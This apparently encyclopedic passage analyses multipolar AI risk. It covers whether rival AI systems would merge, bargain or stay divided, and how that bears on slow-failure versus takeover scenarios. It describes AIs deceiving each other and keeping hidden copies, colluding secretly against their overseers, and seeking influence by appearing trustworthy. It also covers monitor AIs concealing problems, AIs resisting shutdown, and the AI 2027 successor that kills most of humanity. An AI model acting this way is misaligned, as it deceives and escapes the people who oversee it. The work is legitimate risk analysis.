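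Companies can merge too, but the merged company must keep supervising managers and employees who have their own aims. The AIs would need to check their successor only once, while building it. Dai thought checking a successor during construction would be much easier than proving what an existing AI was running, and suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

A successor that maximizes a weighted average of two AIs' goals may not divide resources in proportion to the weights. Suppose A and B each care only about their own project, and every extra unit spent on a project adds the same value. A successor that gives A's project a weight of 0.6 and B's a weight of 0.4 will spend all 100 units on A's, because each unit counts for more there. If the value of each project instead rises with the logarithm of its resources, so that every doubling adds the same amount,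 the successor will divide them 60–40. The two AIs would therefore have to agree on exactly how to measure their goals, or tell the successor how much to spend on each.

AI systems that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to share a goal, perhaps with a trusted third party to check that everyone had done so. Dai pointed out that this could stop short of a singleton, because once only two groups remained, there would be no third party to do the checking.

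The largest obstacle to all of these plans is that nobody knows how to prove what an advanced AI wants. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* points out that AIs may have no explicit list of goals to combine, and compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Building a successor avoids some of this difficulty, but developers train today's models rather than writing their goals line by line. To reliably give a successor the goals they had agreed on, two AIs would have to solve much of the alignment problem that human developers face. Each would also have to make sure that the other had not hidden a flaw in the design.

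Bargaining over the shares would be difficult while power was shifting. In the example, A accepts 60 units because B would otherwise attack immediately. But if B needs six months to prepare an attack, and A will be much stronger by then, A can refuse to negotiate and wait.

Each would also have reason to deceive the other. B might claim to have a secret weapon that gives it an even chance of winning, and ask for half. Either might hand over its data centres but keep a hidden copy of itself, ready to take them back. They could reduce the danger by transferring their resources in small steps, so that neither had much to gain by stopping. But this would not reveal a hidden copy, and it would give a fast-growing AI more time to change its mind.

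### States that united by choice

States have rarely given up their independence without being conquered. The best-known exception is the United States. After independence, the thirteen states belonged to a loose confederation whose Congress could not levy taxes. Britain still held forts on American territory, and Spain had closed the lower Mississippi to American trade. In 1787 delegates from twelve of the states drafted a constitution for a much stronger union, and all thirteen had ratified it by 1790.

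The political scientist William Riker, in *Federalism* (1964), argued that leaders accept such bargains because they face a military or diplomatic threat, or hope to benefit from their combined strength. Joseph Parent similarly argued in *Uniting States* (2011) that states unite voluntarily only when they face a severe and lasting threat that endangers them about equally, and when leaders can use a crisis to persuade the public. Most threats are too brief or too uneven, so states form ordinary alliances, which they can leave.

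The American states also had to solve a commitment problem. Small states feared that large ones would outvote them, so the constitution gave every state two senators and provided that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. This protection has lasted for more than two centuries, but the constitution did not settle whether a state could leave. Eleven states tried to leave in 1860–61, and the union defeated them in a civil war. Egypt and Syria united in 1958, but Syria left after three years.

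Riker and Parent argue that states usually unite against an outside enemy. The thirteen American states formed one stronger country in a world that still had several great powers. If all the leading AIs united, they would have no such enemy, unless they regarded humans as one. They might still unite to avoid the damage of fighting. Governments have never been able to verify each other's goals, so if AIs learn to do this, the rarity of unions between states is only weak evidence that AIs would not unite. If AIs can't, they will have much the same reasons for distrust that states have had.

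### The treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes how rival AIs might reach such an agreement. In one of its two endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs have both developed goals their makers did not intend. The two countries are close to war, and their AIs help negotiate a peace treaty. Under the treaty, the AIs will jointly design a successor, Consensus-1, to keep the peace for the benefit of all humanity.

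Consensus-1 is really a compromise between the goals of the two AIs that gives the more powerful American AI a larger share. Both countries gradually replace their computer chips with new ones that run only Consensus-1 and reveal any tampering. Once they finish, neither government has an AI that would help it break the treaty. Consensus-1 later kills most of humanity with biological weapons.

The treaty deals with some of the obstacles to union. Nuclear weapons make war damaging for both countries, so the stronger AI has reason to share. Gradually replacing the chips limits what either side could gain by cheating at any one time. But the new chips can prove only which program is running. The two AIs must still work out that program's goals, and the scenario assumes they are intelligent enough to do so.

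The AIs also have to make the deal without their governments' knowledge. *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, another of Dai's essays, argues that an AI that lets humans shut it down or change its goals probably could not merge with one that does not, since humans could later undo its side of the bargain. If AIs outside human control merged and were much more effective as a result, their rivals would be under pressure to give up human control too. In *AI 2027*, people give it up unknowingly because they rely on AI advisers to tell them whether the treaty is safe. A government would be more likely to discover whose goals Consensus-1 served if it could have experts or AIs independent of both designers inspect it.

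## What would lasting rivalry or collapse mean for slow-failure scenarios?

A slow-failure scenario requires AI systems to stay divided only until humans can no longer take back control. If one system defeats the others after that point, humans have already lost, and the collapse of the rivalry changes only which systems are in control. If one system wins earlier, the result is an ordinary takeover rather than a slow failure. Lasting rivalry would not necessarily protect people either, because AI systems could compete in ways that leave less and less for humans.

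### The fast-takeover objection

The case against slow-failure scenarios has three premises:

1. Some AI systems will become far more capable than others.
2. A large enough gap will let the leader take control of the world.
3. The leader will want to.

Therefore the multipolar phase will be short, and any catastrophe will be a takeover.

Bostrom's argument for the first premise, in *Superintelligence*, depends on how quickly an AI project goes from human level to superintelligence. If the change takes days or weeks, a second project is unlikely to be going through it at the same time, but if it takes decades, several projects could be.

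Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think large gaps will matter even if progress is gradual. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argue in their 2025 book that humans will lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). On the book's website, in *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they point out that human society pulled away from chimpanzee society slowly at first but is now far ahead of it. This comparison is better evidence that AIs could leave humans far behind than that one AI could leave the others behind, because AI developers constantly copy each other, whereas chimpanzees could not copy human inventions.

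The second premise is Bostrom's claim that a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Whether a lead of a few months would be enough depends on how fast AI improves itself and whether the leader can attack before its rivals can defend themselves.

For the third premise, Bostrom compared an AI with a human government. A government with a decisive advantage might hold back from taking total control because it fears losing what it has, doubts that the attempt would work, or cannot get its own officials to cooperate. An AI might have none of these reasons to hold back, but it would also need a reason to act, which means having goals that total control serves much better than sharing power does.

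Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion about catastrophe does not follow, because the multipolar phase could be short by historical standards and still outlast human control.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that it hardly matters whether one AI or several carry out a plan against humanity. They tell a story with one very capable AI partly because more would distract readers. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, they compare humans ruling over rival AIs to children ruling a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths' fights with one another keep the children safe only until the sociopaths see that they could take the children's treasure and share it. So Yudkowsky and Soares mainly argue that humans could not stay in charge by keeping AIs divided, which could be true even if the AIs remained separate after humans lost control.

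### Christiano's reply

Christiano expected the same basic problems to arise inside a single laboratory if progress was very fast. This reply works less well for the half of his story in which companies manipulate customers and police forces hide crime, because that half requires many organisations to use AI.

Influence-seeking does not depend on rivalry between AI systems. *What failure looks like* argues that training rewards whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence will perform well because that is how it gets more. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, an influence-seeker's best strategy is to seem trustworthy. This could happen with one AI or a million, so a system that defeated all its rivals might still seek influence.

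Christiano's final catastrophe, in which many automated systems fail together, can happen without a joint plan. The systems with the most influence would have reason to restrain the others, since they have the most to lose from chaos, but a breakdown can still spread. After China's president Yuan Shikai died in 1916, military commanders took power in their own regions and fought each other for years. Once each commander expected the central government to fail, he had less reason to obey it.

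Christiano described the loss of control more concretely in a podcast interview with AXRP (2021). Suppose people have delegated their work to 100 billion AI workers and then have no other way to get it done. The AI workers could stop them from going back, and nearly everyone doing anything in the world is an AI that does not want to go back. This could happen whether the workers belonged to one system or many, so Christiano's scenario requires rivalry to last only until the delegation is complete, if it requires rivalry at all.

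### Critch and the production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch sees competition itself as a large part of the danger. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes companies that buy software to help their managers and find that it can replace them. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until they can mine, build and sell without human involvement. Regulators cannot follow what they are doing, and it is hard to prove harm in court because the companies sell people excellent goods at very low prices. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need.

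Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, but the ending is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which still gets there even if one person wanders off and someone else takes the lead. Fixing or shutting down one AI company would therefore not be enough, because another would take its place.

A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could also join this network, compete just as hard and pay them its profits. Competition alone would therefore not obviously harm people, at least those who own shares.

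Suppose two companies of equal size can each grow by 20 per cent a year if they reinvest all their profits. One does so, while the other pays a quarter of its profits to people and grows by 15 per cent a year. After 50 years, the second company is about 1,000 times its original size, but its share of the two companies' total has fallen from half to about 11 per cent. Its owners are very rich if its property is secure, but they may end up with nothing if the larger company can take it. The second company could avoid this disadvantage by reinvesting everything now and paying people later, as long as its goals did not change while it waited.

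Competition is therefore most dangerous if AI systems already serve people badly, or if the strongest systems can ignore property rights. Critch's scenario requires rivalry to continue until humans can no longer stop the automated companies. If one system absorbed all the companies before then, it would no longer have to neglect people to keep up with competitors, though it might neglect them anyway.

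### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control even if no AI ever tried to seize power. People influence institutions partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers and customers, and culture needs people to create it and pass it on. As AI takes over these roles, institutions lose much of their reason to serve people. For instance, a government that gets nearly all its revenue from automated companies has less to fear from a general strike. Competition makes the problem worse, because organisations that keep relying on people lose ground to those that do not.

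This argument requires rivalry between companies or states, but not between AI systems. Companies could all use copies of one model and still feel pressure to replace their workers. The pressure might weaken under a single world government, but that government might need its citizens less than rival states need theirs, since it would have no foreign enemy to fight.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents, rather than one caused by a single agent and a single decisive event. This classification describes how control is lost but doesn't specify how many powers remain afterward.

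### Which comes first?

Humans have lost control, as the term is used here, when they could not regain it even if most of them agreed to try. Suppose that in each month the AI systems remain rivals, there is a 2 per cent chance that humans lose control and a 1 per cent chance that one AI defeats the rest. The rivalry then has only about a 30 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but in about two-thirds of cases humans lose control before any AI wins. Someone can therefore be almost certain that the rivalry will collapse and still think a slow failure more likely than a takeover.

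Faster AI progress would probably raise both the risk of collapse and the risk of losing control. If both doubled, slow failure would still come first in about two-thirds of cases. If the risk of collapse quadrupled while the risk of losing control doubled, the two would be about equally likely to come first. The fast-takeover objection therefore holds only if faster progress helps a leader defeat its rivals more than it speeds up the transfer of work and decisions to AI.

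Loss of control might also come at different times in different places. The AI systems of two great powers might escape control while a third country kept control of its own. If one AI then conquered all three countries, the slow-failure account would be right about most of the world and the takeover account about the third country.

### If rivalry lasts

A lasting balance among AI systems could fail to protect humans. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves. They remained rivals and kept a rough balance, partly by making sure each got a share. In the simple models of state rivalry, a balance protects only the powers that others need as allies, and humans might have little to offer a far more capable AI. One of Critch's stories ends this way, with three automated organisations dividing the Earth into sectors to avoid fighting. Each builds as fast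 as it can within its own sector in case the agreement fails, and humans die out.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several superintelligences would be safer than one, because some might share human values and humans could join coalitions. But persistent conflict between the AIs could make several more dangerous than one.

People would probably see many signs of a slow failure but find them hard to interpret. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as labour's share of national income and AI's role in companies' decisions. But a fall in labour's share could also mean that people work less because they are richer. In *What failure looks like*, incomes rise for a while, and informed people disagree about whether things are going well. If developers quickly fix every small failure, there may be no medium-sized accident to alarm the public before a very large one.

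Humans would have more time to act in this case than in any other, but a company or country that acted alone would put itself at a disadvantage. In one version of the production web, countries with strict regulations lose business and relax them. By the time people want to shut the automated companies down, governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. Effective action would therefore have to start early and include most of the leading competitors.

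Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that gradual accounts underestimate how strongly people would resist. These accounts describe feedback that makes the danger worse, such as automation leading to more automation, but not feedback that might slow it. Workers, voters and religious groups respond when their lives change, and they might act on what they expect AI to do, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause a run on it. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt change in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, possibly before the technology exists.

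This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but a weaker reason to expect people to succeed in resisting it. In Christiano's scenario, reformers do not know what to change, and states that slow down fall behind. Unless resistance led to rules that bind competitors, it might only determine which of them falls behind first.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 critique, similarly doubts that people would fail to respond as problems appeared. It guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is aligned, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. The main question is whether people could still take the decisions back if they turned out to be wrong about the AI. *The Risk of Gradual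 Disempowerment from AI* agrees that other disasters could come earlier and faster, but considers gradual disempowerment a major problem for any world that survives them. These views are compatible, because a danger can be fairly unlikely overall if something else usually happens first, and still be the main danger once the others have passed.

### If one system wins before humans lose control

In this case the fast-takeover objection holds. When one system takes over, companies may already have replaced many workers and governments may already rely on AI advice, but people could still have reversed these changes. The slow-failure story would have described real trends but been wrong about how they would end.

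The winner might be a government or company that still controls its AI. Rendall and colleagues note that a decisive advantage could let a state replace international anarchy with a hierarchy it leads, but that a superintelligence that escaped control might take the top position itself. If a state wins, most people may lose their freedom, but some humans remain in charge. That disaster would result from concentrated power rather than loss of control over AI, and it would have different remedies.

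The public might see few warning signs. A leader could stop releasing its best models, buy far more computing power than its customers seem to need, or make discoveries that its released models could not have made. Rival laboratories might suffer a series of unexplained failures. Each of these has innocent explanations, and the people best placed to know the real cause would work for the leader.

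They could still pause the project, restrict what the AI can reach or warn their government, but they might have only weeks. One ending of *AI 2027* depends on developers pausing at the last minute to solve alignment. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that this was a "terrifying path" and not something to aim for.

A partial slow failure could also make a takeover easier. An AI that wants to seize power has less to do if software already runs the factories, power stations and armies. Keeping people in important roles may therefore be useful even if a fast takeover is the only serious danger.

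### If one system wins afterwards

Suppose humans lose the ability to regain control in 2040, while many AI systems are competing, and one AI defeats its rivals in 2045. The fast-takeover objection would be correct that the multipolar order does not last, but humans would already have lost control in the way the slow-failure account describes.

The new ruler could still matter enormously to them. Judah had long been an Assyrian vassal when the Assyrian empire collapsed. Egypt and then Babylon took control of it, and Babylon destroyed Jerusalem and deported many of the people. Similarly, an AI that won in 2045 might kill people several rivals had left alone, or protect people the others had neglected. A war between the AIs could also destroy what humans need to live.

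The useful warnings would come before 2040 and would look like the warnings of lasting rivalry. Later signs would be clearer but of little use. For example, generals might give orders that automated forces ignored, or a government might try to shut down a system and find that the agencies responsible for doing so depended on it. People might still help one AI against another, but they would need to have something that AI could not easily get elsewhere, and a way to make it keep its promises afterwards.

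This case also shows why preventing a singleton is not enough to keep people in control. Better security might stop the leading AI from disabling its rivals in 2045, but people would still have lost control five years earlier. To keep control, they would have needed limits on how much they delegated, or AI systems that actually served them.

### If the systems unite by agreement

A union of AI systems could lead to either kind of failure, depending on when it happened. If the systems united secretly while humans could still switch them off, the result would be a takeover by several systems acting together. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the danger to be greatest when humans seem about to build a superintelligence that shares their values. Misaligned AIs might then see their last chance to gain lasting power, which would give them an unusually strong reason to cooperate. If the systems united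 only after humans had lost control, the slow-failure account would still be right about how humans lost control.

People might notice that AIs built by competitors had begun to recommend the same policies, or that AIs monitoring one another had stopped reporting problems. But similar training could explain the similar advice, and fewer reports might mean that the systems had become safer. To find out whether the monitors were hiding problems, inspectors could secretly plant faults and check whether the monitors reported them. That would work only if the monitors could not recognise the test, so people would still need a way to check the systems that did not depend on AIs with a reason to deceive them.

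Humans could also arrange a union themselves, by having governments merge their AI projects under shared control. This would end the rivalry that drives much of Critch's story, and nobody would have to automate faster just to keep up. But governments would then depend on getting a single system right, with no independent rival they could use to check it.
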